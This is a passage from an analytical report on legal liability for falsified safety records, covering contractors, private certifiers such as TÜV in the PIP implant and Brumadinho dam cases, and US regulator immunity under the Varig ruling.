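Penalties are usually highest when someone is hurt. OWHSP reports that a contractor paid A$310,000 under the same Queensland mining law after a fatal accident, almost ten times the fine for the missed health assessments. But anyone claiming compensation for harm must prove that the defendant caused it. About 6,500 people joined a lawsuit over the shipyard where Hubbard worked, and at one point sought $27 billion from his employer, Tetra Tech. They settled for $1.5 million, and their lawyer later acknowledged that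 they could never have proved causation, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge clears Navy contractor's $1.5 million settlement with Hunters Point residents*. Falsification can make causation harder to prove, because the false result replaces the measurement that would have shown what people were exposed to.

### When a contractor falsifies the operator's records

In many legal systems, an operator that hires a contractor to do a safety test still has a duty to have the test done, which lawyers call a non-delegable duty. If the contractor fakes the test, the operator has broken its duty too, even if it chose the contractor carefully, so it has a reason to check the contractor's work.

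Some companies that commission work have no such duty. In 2020 an electrical explosion killed a contractor's worker at a power station being built for Korea Midland Power. According to Asia Economy's *Supreme Court*, South Korea's highest court ruled that the power company was not liable under the occupational safety act but let the construction contractor's conviction stand.

Under the main international conventions on nuclear liability, signed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, people who are injured or whose property is damaged in a nuclear accident can claim only from the operator, and they don't have to prove that it was at fault. The operator can recover the money from a supplier only if their written contract says so, or from an individual who intended to cause the damage. An engineer who forges a cable report normally intends only to get the cable accepted. A supplier whose forged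 report led to a meltdown might therefore owe the victims nothing. Limiting claims to the operator makes it clear whom victims should sue, and means that only one company per plant needs insurance against an accident. The rule doesn't protect suppliers from prosecution, or from claims for the cost of replacing bad parts before an accident happens.

Contracts can shift the cost again. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses, and a liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other. Governments sometimes grant an indemnity by statute. Bloomberg Law's *Lennar Prevails in San Francisco Shipyard Legal Costs Dispute* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US court ordered the government to pay Lennar, a developer at the shipyard, $119,096 for the cost of defending a lawsuit about the cleanup. The court relied on a 1993 law that protects companies that acquire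 former military land.

Some penalties apply directly to the contractor, regardless of its contract with the operator. In the United States, the most important law of this kind, besides those that make falsifying records a crime, is the False Claims Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money or causes someone else to make one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a manager who avoids asking about suspicious results can still make the company liable. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

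Per-claim penalties can nearly double the amount a defendant owes. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a judgment of about $31 million against a salesman accused of taking part in a kickback scheme, made up of $16.3 million in tripled damages and $14.7 million in penalties. The total was nearly six times the government's loss.

The act is also the source of the US whistleblower rewards, because private citizens can sue under it on the government's behalf. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of the 1,698 new cases in the 2025 financial year, and whistleblower suits produced $5.6 billion of the $6.88 billion recovered, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. But the act would not apply to a private company that falsified tests of its own plant and charged the government nothing.

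A government can also exclude a contractor from new public contracts. In the United States, exclusion usually lasts up to three years. The lost business can far exceed any fine, but exclusion also hurts a government that has few other suppliers.

### South Korea's cable forgeries

The cable maker JS Cable, the testing firm Saehan and others had altered the test reports for the reactor cable, and an anonymous tip exposed them. The head of KHNP, the state-owned operator, stepped down over the affair in 2013, Bellona reported. By October, prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former KHNP chief executive and a vice president of the power company Kepco, over several kinds of forged nuclear documents, World Nuclear News reported. Baek's *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts* reports that an adviser to JS Cable named Eom received ten years in prison.

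Courts also jailed lower-ranking people in a separate case about forged safety certificates. Two KHNP engineers received prison terms of 14 months to two years for taking bribes, and four suppliers received eight to 14 months, according to Business Standard's *S Korea jails nuclear workers over bribe scandal*.

The companies paid little compared with the damage. KHNP sued JS Cable and others for about 400 billion won over two reactors under construction, Shin-Kori 3 and 4. The courts refused to award the roughly 320 billion won claimed for delays, because other defective parts had also held up the work. They accepted about 100 billion won of losses from retesting and replacing the cable, but ordered the defendants to pay only 13.5 billion. The supply contracts capped liability at the total contract amount, and the appeal court held that the cap applied even to intentional wrongdoing. The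 Supreme Court upheld the result.

KHNP therefore had to bear about 86 billion won of the loss that the court attributed to the forged reports. Philip Andrews-Speed wrote that KHNP itself told its reviewer to make the cable results acceptable. If he is right, this outcome is less unfair to KHNP than it looks. But KHNP belongs to the state, so the public ultimately bore KHNP's share of the loss.

### Injury records at the Tennessee Valley Authority

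The Shaw Group, through its subsidiary Stone & Webster, maintained nuclear plants for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US public utility. Part of its pay depended on keeping worker injuries low. Its safety manager, Walter Cardin, misclassified or understated more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, so they would not count. As a result, the company collected more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses, according to ISHN's *Contractor falsified safety, health records in order to collect bonuses* (2012).

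The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, cited the company in 2007 and referred the matter to the Justice Department. The company paid $6.2 million to settle the civil case. In 2012 a jury convicted Cardin of eight counts of major fraud, each carrying up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Stone & Webster held a ten-year contract with TVA worth over $1 billion, so even a short exclusion would probably have cost it much more than the settlement.

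The records in this case were injury logs, which measure safety but are not equipment tests. The bonus gave the company a reason to falsify them that it would not have had if TVA had only collected the figures. An operator that pays for good safety results needs a second source to check them against, such as clinic records or insurance claims.

### Swapped soil at Hunters Point

The US Navy hired Tetra Tech EC, an engineering firm, to find and remove radioactive contamination at the former Hunters Point shipyard in San Francisco. Technicians had to take soil from marked spots and send it to a laboratory. If a sample was too radioactive, the firm had to clean the area further and sample it again. One supervisor, Hubbard, admitted that in 2012 he filled a bucket with clean soil from elsewhere, emptied the real samples from their bags and refilled the bags from the bucket. He left the technicians'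 markings on the bags, so the paperwork matched. A second supervisor, Stephen Rolfe, estimated that he told his team to fetch clean soil about twenty times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Radiation Control Technician Supervisors Sentenced For Falsifying Former Hunter's Point Naval Shipyard* (2018).

Several parties can claim some credit for discovering the falsification. The US Navy (2018) wrote that it had found the falsification through its normal review procedures. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Navy noticed discrepancies in the data, and Tetra Tech then investigated and reported them. NRC investigators concluded that two workers had acted deliberately. Former workers began filing whistleblower suits in 2013, claiming that Tetra Tech had told them to swap samples.

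In December 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in an audit that 90% to 97% of soil samples in two areas were potentially compromised or falsified, Courthouse News Service reports. If so, the falsification probably went well beyond what the two supervisors admitted.

Both supervisors were sentenced to eight months in prison; one was fined $10,000 and the other $2,000. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal, the government alleged in its civil suit that executives of the Tetra Tech unit had directed the scheme. The criminal cases that the Justice Department announced in 2018 were against the two supervisors, one of whom, Hubbard, had reported to a project manager and a field superintendent. Mission Local (2026) writes that the company admitted the falsification in court in 2018, but the supervisors, not the company, pleaded guilty.

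Tetra Tech agreed to pay $57 million plus interest for the alleged fraud, and a separate $40 million towards the cleanup. It denied the allegations behind the cleanup claim and filed a counterclaim arguing that the Navy itself had contaminated the site, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. In November 2025 Judge James Donato declined to approve the fraud settlement, writing that the government had justified it with "a quarter of a page of bromides" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re United States' Settlement and Relators' Shares Under False Claims Act*, 2025). He approved the same sum in August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge approves $57M Tetra Tech False Claims Act settlement* (2026).

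Seven whistleblowers received 21% of the $57 million, or nearly $12 million. They also asked for a share of the $40 million, but Donato refused because the cleanup claim, though based on the same facts, fell under a different law and did not depend on fraud.

The Navy paid Tetra Tech more than $250 million between 2006 and 2012. If a court had treated all of that as lost, triple damages would have come to at least $750 million. The suit covered more than 200 invoices, so penalties at the period's maximum of $11,000 per claim would have added about $2 million. The fraud settlement was less than 8% of that combined total. A court might have awarded much less than that total at trial, though, because the Navy did get some real work for its money.

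Before the settlements, the commission fined the firm $7,000 but waived the fine on appeal, and the firm kept winning federal work, according to a Curbed SF news article that the campaign group PEER reposted as *Firm at Center of Hunters Point Fraud Scandal Rewarded*.

### What the companies stood to gain

Whether a penalty makes falsification unprofitable depends on how likely the company is to have to pay it. The TVA case is the easiest to judge because the gain is known. Shaw paid $6.2 million for bonuses of at least $2.5 million, so falsification would have been unprofitable only if the company put the chance of having to pay at 40% or more. ISHN also reports that Shaw paid back twice the bonuses, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Few companies whose own safety manager keeps the injury log are likely to think the chance is that high.

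JS Cable sold cable for 5.5 billion won soon after twice failing to obtain certification in 2004, according to the American Nuclear Society's *South Korea nuclear power*. Its profit on the sale isn't known, but a liability cap can make selling a bad part worth the risk. If a supplier makes a 20% profit on a contract and can never owe more than the contract price, it will expect to come out ahead whenever it puts the chance of having to pay below 20%, however much damage the part could do. Only the threat of prison or of losing later contracts can then deter it.

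The government alleged that Tetra Tech gained unearned award fees and avoided further cleanup work at Hunters Point, according to Peoples Gazette's *Tetra Tech to pay $57 million over falsifying soil test results* (2026). Nobody has published a total for these gains. If the company had expected a 50% chance of being caught, payments of $97 million would have offset a gain of up to $48.5 million. The payments also came more than a decade after the sampling, and a penalty deters a company less if it can invest the money in the meantime.

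The Queensland company's fine of A$32,500 was small but may have been adequate. If a health assessment costs A$500, skipping two saves A$1,000, and the fine outweighs that saving on average even if the regulator catches only one such company in 32. The true gain may have been larger, because a labour supplier earns nothing from a worker who is waiting for a doctor. The director's personal fine of A$4,000 is harder to defend, since he made the decision but the company paid most of the fines. OWHSP reports that a general manager who invented a doctor's findings in another Queensland case was fined A$5,000.

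### Lower penalties for companies that come forward

Many regulators reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own violation. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the economic argument for this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the penalty for a false record is $1 million and the regulator catches 40% of offenders. A company that keeps quiet then pays $400,000 on average. If the regulator charges $390,000 for a self-reported violation, reporting is cheaper. The discount barely weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to falsify a record still expects to pay almost as much as before.

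When companies report their own violations, the regulator saves the cost of investigating them. Kaplow and Shavell add that paying a fixed penalty spares companies the risk of a much larger one, which matters if they dislike risk. Reporting a falsified safety record also lets someone replace the bad part before it fails.

Critics object that such discounts make falsification cheaper, and a discount that is too large does. If the regulator in the example cut the penalty by 75%, a company could falsify a record, report itself and pay $250,000. Falsification would then be profitable whenever the gain exceeded $250,000, instead of $400,000 as before. Regulators rarely know the chance of detection, so they can easily set the discount too high.

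The discount also weakens deterrence if a company can wait to see whether it is likely to be caught before reporting. Suppose that half the time an employee threatens to talk, which raises the chance of detection to 70%, and half the time no one does and the chance is 10%. The average is still 40%. But the company can now report and pay $390,000 if it hears a threat, and otherwise stay silent and face a 10% chance of paying $1 million. Its expected cost is then $245,000, compared with $400,000 without the discount, so the discount has removed more than a third of the deterrent. The regulator can prevent this by charging more for reports made once detection is likely. If it charged $690,000 after a threat, the expected cost would return to $395,000.

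Companies seem to come forward late. British Nuclear Fuels informed its regulator on the day a newspaper contacted it, Tetra Tech reported its discrepancies after the Navy had noticed them, and Chubu Electric came forward ten months after the whistleblower's tip.

Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce damages from three times the loss to two if the company discloses the fraud within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully and does not yet know of any investigation. Leaving aside penalties per claim and legal fees, a company can expect to save money by disclosing only if it thinks it otherwise has more than a two-thirds chance of having to pay triple damages. The discount is therefore unlikely to make falsification much cheaper, but it also gives most companies little reason to disclose.

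The EPA offers companies more for reporting themselves. It can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and meets other conditions, but it can still recover whatever the company saved by not complying. Recovering those savings addresses much of the objection to leniency, because it leaves a company that falsifies and then confesses no better off than one that complied.

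A guilty plea also reduces the fine, but it helps the regulator much less. In the Queensland company's case, the magistrate considered A$40,000 to A$50,000 the starting point for such an offence, then set a lower fine because of the company's early plea, clean record and remorse. The plea saved the court a trial, but the regulator had already found the missing assessments.

All these discounts go to the company. An employee who falsified a record may face prison if his employer reports it, so he has a strong reason to hide it from both his employer and the regulator. Prosecutors could offer leniency to individuals who come forward before anyone suspects them. This would also give each person involved a reason to speak before the others do.

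## Liability of private certifiers and the division of damages

An operator that falsified its safety records may be bankrupt by the time its victims sue. They then often seek damages from the certifier, which vouched for the operator and usually has insurance, although they never hired the certifier and many had never heard of it. TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, two German testing companies that are separate despite the shared name, have faced thousands of such claims. TÜV Rheinland certified a French maker of breast implants that secretly used industrial silicone, and a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD declared a mining dam stable four months before it collapsed.

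### What a certifier owes to strangers

A certifier's contract is with its client, so normally only the client can sue for breach of contract. Anyone else has to sue in tort, which covers wrongs outside contracts. What they must prove depends mainly on what the certifier knew.

If a certifier knew that its certificate was false, it deceived the people it expected to rely on the certificate, and they can generally claim their losses. English and American courts treat a certifier the same way if it signed without caring whether the certificate was true. If the certifier believed the certificate but checked carelessly, a victim has to show that the certifier owed them a duty of care and that a reasonably careful certifier would have found the problem.

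Operators often deceive certifiers, but that excuses a certifier only if ordinary care would not have exposed the deception. The Hong Kong officials who accepted certificates older than the netting at Wang Fuk Court were deceived, but they were also careless, because they could have compared the dates. A contractor who sent perfect forgeries and swapped the samples on the way to the laboratory might have fooled even a careful inspector.

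Courts are reluctant to recognise a duty of care to strangers who have only lost money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had approved the books of an insolvent company, and a lender that relied on the accounts lost its money. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for carelessness, because they could then owe unlimited sums to people they knew nothing about. It did let the lender pursue a claim for fraud.

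Courts are more willing to hold certifiers liable when someone is hurt. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a claim against a classification society, which certifies ships. Its surveyor had let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and the ship sank. The claimants had lost only cargo, and shipping law already divided such losses between cargo owners and shipowners. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed.

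Many American courts follow section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law. Under this rule, someone who carelessly performs a safety service for a client can be liable for a stranger's injury in any of three situations: the carelessness increased the danger, the client had handed over a duty it owed to the stranger, or someone relied on the work. That person need not be the victim. For example, patients rarely read an implant's certificate, but a surgeon would not use an implant without one.

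### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not cleared for human use. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* reports that up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received the implants between 2001 and 2010, and that they ruptured more often than other implants. PIP went into liquidation after the scandal, and its insurer covered only women who had received their implants in France. DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants* reports that the EU Court of Justice rejected a German woman's challenge to that limit. The certifier was the only defendant with money left to pay damages to most of the other women.

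In the European Union, a manufacturer of high-risk medical devices needs approval from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has authorised. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland in 1997 to assess its quality system and the design of its implants. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to French police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved gel from TÜV, and a French court convicted him of fraud.

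Elisabeth Schmitt, a German pensioner, demanded €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. Before deciding her case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court to interpret the medical devices directive. Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017) sets out the German court's three questions: whether a certifier that culpably broke its obligations was directly liable to patients without limit, whether it had a general duty to examine the devices, and whether it had to inspect business records or make unannounced visits.

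In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general obligation to do any of these checks, but must take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The law firm Bristows notes that the court left notified bodies some discretion in how they work, subject to a general duty of due diligence. The court also found that the directive gives patients no direct and unlimited claim, so national courts must decide under their own law whether a notified body has to pay.

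Under the ruling, a certifier has to act on warning signs but has no general duty to look where it would be most likely to find them, which gives it an incentive not to look. A certifier that never opens the purchase ledger is unlikely to discover that the manufacturer is buying the wrong gel. The duty of due diligence reduces this problem only if national courts interpret it strictly. Notified bodies also certify lifts and pressure equipment, and Verbruggen and van Leeuwen discuss the judgment's wider consequences for private certification in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*.

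### How German and French courts differed

In June 2017 the German court rejected Schmitt's claim (DW, *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants*, 2017). The judges saw no evidence that should have made TÜV suspicious, so they did not have to decide whether it owed patients a duty. In February 2020 the same court held in another PIP case that a certifier can be liable to patients in tort, because medical device law is partly meant to protect them. It sent that case back to a lower court. German patients could therefore sue a certifier, but they still had to prove that it had been careless.

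French judges took a stricter view of what a careful certifier would have noticed. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV in February 2021 to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The total comes to about €39 million. The judges said there was an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. An auditor can find such a mismatch by comparing purchases with recorded use, as with the missing pump seals.

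But TÜV would have needed PIP's purchase records to make that comparison, and the EU court said it had no general duty to examine them. The Aix judges seem to have thought that a careful certifier would have asked for the records anyway, while the German judges were unwilling to assume this. The French and German courts therefore disagreed more about how suspicious a certifier must be of its own client than about whether patients can sue.

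In May 2021 a Paris appeal court also found TÜV negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women, as Reuters' *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021) reports. TÜV replied that others were to blame, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021). TÜV has a point, since PIP deliberately hid the evidence, but hiding the gel would have been much harder if TÜV had inspected without warning.

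Individual awards can be much larger than €3,000. In early 2023 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to the women's lawyers, quoted in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The lawyers called the decision a benchmark for other victims. At that average, TÜV would owe 13,000 women about €215 million, but injuries differ and these 13 may not be typical.

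The EU changed its rules partly because of PIP. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits of device makers, but stated that the recommendation created no new rights or obligations. A 2017 regulation made these audits compulsory at least once every five years. Under that rule, PIP would have faced at least one surprise visit between 2001 and 2010.

### The stability declaration at Brumadinho

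On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam operated by the mining company Vale collapsed at the Córrego do Feijão iron mine in Brumadinho, Brazil. Tailings are the wet waste left over from processing ore. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen, which stood directly below the dam, and killed 270 people, or 272 counting the unborn children of two pregnant women, as the families do.

In Brazil, a specialised auditor must issue a stability declaration for each dam twice a year, and a mine must stop using a dam that lacks one, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary issued one for the Brumadinho dam in September 2018. ECCHR's *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026), by a human rights group that supports a criminal complaint against a TÜV SÜD manager, gives the investigators' account of how this happened.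 Several other firms had refused to certify the dam because of safety defects. The subsidiary's staff also pointed out defects, but Vale did not adequately repair them. Internal emails suggest that the staff feared losing Vale's other business if they refused to sign. According to the investigators, they then lowered the standard so that the dam would pass.

Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is the strength of the material divided by the load on it. At a factor of 1, the dam is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for a sudden loss of strength in the wet tailings, but experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. If the engineers had overestimated the strength by 10%, the true factor would have been 0.99, low enough for the dam to fail.

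As with the heat-ageing of reactor cable, the dispute is mainly about whether the engineers had technical reasons for the threshold they chose, or chose it because the dam would have failed a stricter one. Minas Gerais state prosecutors therefore rely on emails from May 2018, which they say show that staff knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale.

TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. In a statement quoted in TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*, it said that the declarations complied with the law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued them, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. The inspection is some evidence in its favour, but inspectors cannot tell by looking at a dam how close the wet tailings inside it are to losing their strength. The company also says nobody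 has conclusively shown that the declaration caused the collapse. The victims argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign, the mine would have restricted its operations and people would have left the area. This argument doesn't require the declaration to have weakened the dam.

### Claims and prosecutions after the collapse

In a civil court in Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two Brazilian municipalities are suing the German parent company for more than €600 million. The company says it had no part in issuing the declarations. A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's wrongs, so what the parent's own employees knew and did matters a great deal.

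Under EU rules on harm abroad, the Munich court must apply Brazilian law. Brazil's environmental law makes anyone who directly or indirectly causes pollution liable, even without fault. If the court treats a certifier as an indirect polluter, the claimants may not have to prove carelessness. The court appointed an expert on Brazilian law in 2023 and an expert on dams in late 2025.

In December 2026 the court began questioning three engineers, mainly to find out what data a German engineer had and whether he could have used them to judge the dam's stability. The first witness, a Brazilian, said he had not discussed technical matters with the German engineer, according to dpa-AFX's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. A lawyer for the claimants said that Brazilian staff had doubts and showed a German engineer a presentation before the decision to certify the dam. Both accounts could be true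 if someone else gave the presentation. The court will probably not rule before 2027.

Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019, but had charged nobody by 1 December 2026, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports that the prosecutors said in May they expected to finish by early 2027. That would leave about two years for a complicated trial before the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029.

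Brazilian prosecutors charged two companies and 16 people in February 2020, but the courts argued for almost three years over which court had jurisdiction. Hearings began in February 2026 and are scheduled to run until May 2027. taz's *Dammbruch im brasilianischen Brumadinho* reports that the defendants include Vale managers and employees of the TÜV SÜD subsidiary, and that the charges include intentional murder. According to Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026), an appeal court reopened the case against Vale's former president, Fábio Schvartsman, in June 2026 because it found enough evidence to continue, which is not a finding of guilt.

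A criminal court may convict the operator and acquit the engineering firm, as happened after another Brazilian dam collapse, which killed 19 people near Mariana in 2015. VogBR, an engineering firm, had declared the dam stable. In September 2026 an appeal court convicted the operator, Samarco, and three of its former managers, but upheld the acquittal of VogBR and its engineer, according to Gazeta's *Justiça condena Samarco e três ex-gerentes por tragédia em Mariana (MG)*. The evidence may be stronger in the Brumadinho case, where prosecutors have the emails.

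Vale settled its main civil case in Brazil much sooner, agreeing with the authorities in 2021 to pay 37.5 billion reais (about €6.1 billion), roughly ten times what the claimants in Munich want from TÜV SÜD. Most of this money pays for collective measures such as infrastructure and income support, and many victims complain that they had no say in the agreement. Vale is also disputing further aid. In July 2026 Brazil's prosecutor general argued before the Supreme Court that lower courts should not have ordered the company to keep paying it, according to Brasil de Fato's *Julgamento no STF pode acabar com o auxílio aos atingidos* (2026).

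Investors had a different kind of claim, because Vale had told them that auditors had certified all its dams as stable. The SEC (2022), the US securities regulator, alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016, obtained fraudulent stability certificates and raised more than $1 billion by selling debt while misleading investors. Vale settled for $56 million without admitting or denying the charges, according to Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million* (2023). The settlement was less than 5.6% of the money Vale raised.

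### Who pays when the operator cannot

When a court finds both the operator and the certifier at fault, it has to divide the loss between them. Suppose a dam collapse causes a loss of 100 million, and a court finds the operator 80% at fault and the certifier 20%. The operator has only 30 million left.

Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole loss from either company. They take 30 million from the operator and the remaining 70 million from the certifier. If each company is liable only for its own share, the certifier pays 20 million and the operator, which owes 80 million, pays the 30 million it has.

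Some American states compromise by holding only defendants above a certain share of fault, often 50%, liable for the whole loss. A legislature can also cap what a certifier owes to victims. The table includes a cap of 10 million.

| Rule | Operator pays | Certifier pays | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 30 million | 70 million | 100 million |
| Liability by share only | 30 million | 20 million | 50 million |
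| Joint and several liability above 50% of fault | 30 million | 20 million | 50 million |
| Liability by share, with the certifier's capped at 10 million | 30 million | 10 million | 40 million |

Joint and several liability makes the certifier cover the 50 million that the operator owes and cannot pay, so the certifier pays three and a half times its share. That looks harsh, but otherwise the victims would bear the loss, although they did nothing wrong. The argument for protecting the certifier is stronger when its fault is very small, because a certifier that was 1% at fault could also have to pay 70 million.

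A company that pays more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others through a contribution claim. Here the certifier has paid 50 million too much, but its claim is worthless because the operator has no money left. If the operator had been solvent, victims could have collected all 100 million from the certifier, which would then have recovered 80 million from the operator. The rule therefore matters a great deal in a case like PIP, where the manufacturer was in liquidation. It should matter less at Brumadinho because Vale can pay.

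Certifiers also limit their liability by contract. A cap in the contract with the operator normally does not bind victims, who never agreed to it, but it can limit the operator's contribution claim. If a solvent operator pays the victims 100 million and the certifier's share is 20 million, a cap of 1 million means the operator recovers only 1 million from the certifier. An operator may also promise to reimburse the certifier for claims by third parties, but that promise is worth little if the disaster bankrupts the operator.

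The division of damages also affects whether a certifier will refuse a certificate. Suppose a certifier would lose 5 million in future profit by refusing a client. If it considers only money, it will refuse when its expected damages exceed 5 million. If it could owe 70 million, it will refuse when it puts the chance of having to pay above about 7%. At 20 million, the threshold rises to 25%. If its liability were capped at 4 million, it would always gain by signing. Liability insurance weakens these incentives unless the insurer checks the certifier's work or raises the premium for careless firms.

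### Should certifiers pay more?

*Gatekeepers* (1986), by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, gives the classic argument for holding certifiers liable. It defines gatekeepers as private parties who can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, as when an accountant refuses to sign the accounts or a certifier refuses a certificate. Making them liable is useful when direct penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer, for example because it can't pay or doesn't expect to be caught. Kraakman also required that gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to stop misconduct, that they be able to stop it reliably even if the wrongdoer looks for alternatives, and that the law be able to make them detect it at a reasonable cost.

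Brumadinho raises doubts about whether certifiers can reliably stop misconduct. If the investigators are right, several firms refused to certify the dam, and Vale found one that would. If an operator can ask five certifiers, and each has an independent 30% chance of signing for a dangerous dam, the chance that at least one signs is 83%. To prevent this, liability would have to make nearly every certifier careful. A regulator could more easily require each certifier to report a refusal, so that the regulator and the next certifier would know about it. Appointing the auditor at random, as in Gujarat, would also stop the operator from shopping around.

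Proving that a certifier was careless can take years, as both TÜV cases show. Some scholars have therefore proposed strict liability, under which a gatekeeper pays whether or not it was careless. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Frank Partnoy proposed making financial gatekeepers cover a percentage of their client's liability for fraud. They could set the percentage by contract, above a legal minimum. John Coffee preferred to cap the gatekeeper's liability at a multiple of its annual income from the client, such as ten times. If a client paid 2 million a year, the cap would be 20 million. The certifier that stood to lose 5 million by refusing would again sign unless it thought the chance of having to pay was above 25%.

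Strict liability would turn certifiers into insurers, and they would charge accordingly. Suppose a certifier charges 100,000 a year per dam, and one certified dam in 1,000 collapses each year with a loss of 100 million. If the certifier had to cover every loss, its expected liability would be 100,000 per dam each year, so it would have to double its fee. This could be desirable if it charged more for dangerous dams and less for safe ones. But Assaf Hamdani warned in *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) that gatekeepers often can't tell good clients from bad ones. They would then charge everyone the same, and honest clients might leave the market. Where certificates are compulsory, honest operators would have to pay more instead.

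Most of the evidence on these arguments comes from finance. Before 1995, auditors in US securities fraud cases were jointly and severally liable, so any one of them could have to pay all the damages. That year Congress largely limited the liability of auditors who had not knowingly taken part in the fraud to their own share. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan, in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (2001), compared companies that went bankrupt before and after the change. After it, auditors were less likely to have warned that a company might not survive. This fits Kraakman's argument, but other things also changed in those years. For example, the economy boomed, which may have made auditors more optimistic.

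More liability does not necessarily make certifiers more accurate. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue American credit rating agencies. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that the agencies then gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being pessimistic. Excessive caution may be more acceptable for a dam than for a bond, because a false certificate can kill hundreds of people while a false warning reduces production somewhat. But if certifiers reject too many sound dams, operators and regulators may stop taking their warnings seriously.

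The same act led to the clearest example of certifiers withdrawing. It exposed rating agencies to expert liability if an issuer included their ratings in its registration documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers include them. Because the rules required ratings in the documents for some asset-backed bonds, sales of those bonds stalled within days. The SEC suspended the requirement, and the market reopened. The threat to withdraw was therefore credible, at least where a few agencies dominated the market and could all refuse at once. A safety test that only two or three laboratories can do would be vulnerable to the same kind of refusal.

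TÜV Rheinland has continued to certify medical devices in Europe despite the French judgments, but smaller certifiers may not survive a judgment of that size. Many notified bodies, the EU's authorized certifiers, stopped certifying medical devices as the EU tightened its supervision of them after the PIP breast implant fraud. In 2023, the EU postponed deadlines for some devices to as late as 2028, partly because too few certifiers were available. Stricter supervision and a heavier workload caused that shortage more than lawsuits did, but victims would gain little from higher liability if it left manufacturers waiting years to have their products checked.

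## Liability of public regulators and their officials

People harmed by a falsified safety record have reason to sue the regulator that accepted it, because a state can pay even when the operator and the certifier cannot, but they seldom win. American courts shield regulators from liability for most decisions about how to inspect, and allow claims mainly when an official broke a specific rule. French courts compensate victims more readily, and courts in Italy and China have sentenced officials to prison.

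### Varig and Berkovitz

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for harm caused by a federal employee's negligence, if a private person would be liable for the same conduct. It excludes claims over a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion. Two Supreme Court cases established how this exclusion applies to regulators.

In 1973 a fire broke out in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris for the airline Varig, and smoke killed most of the passengers. The airline and the passengers' families blamed a waste bin that could not contain a fire, although a federal regulation required it to. They argued that the aviation regulator had been negligent when it approved the aircraft's design in 1958. *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), published by FindLaw, notes that there was no sign that any official had inspected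 the bin. The manufacturer did all the tests, and the regulator only spot-checked them. By the time of the case the regulator had fewer than 400 engineers, while one manufacturer estimated that it would submit about 300,000 drawings for one new wide-body aircraft.

The court unanimously rejected the claim, writing that the regulator's duty was to promote air safety, "not to insure it". An agency that decides how closely to supervise companies has to weigh safety against its limited staff and money, and the judges held that Congress did not want courts to second-guess such decisions through lawsuits. The same protection covered employees who carried out the spot checks as the agency had instructed.

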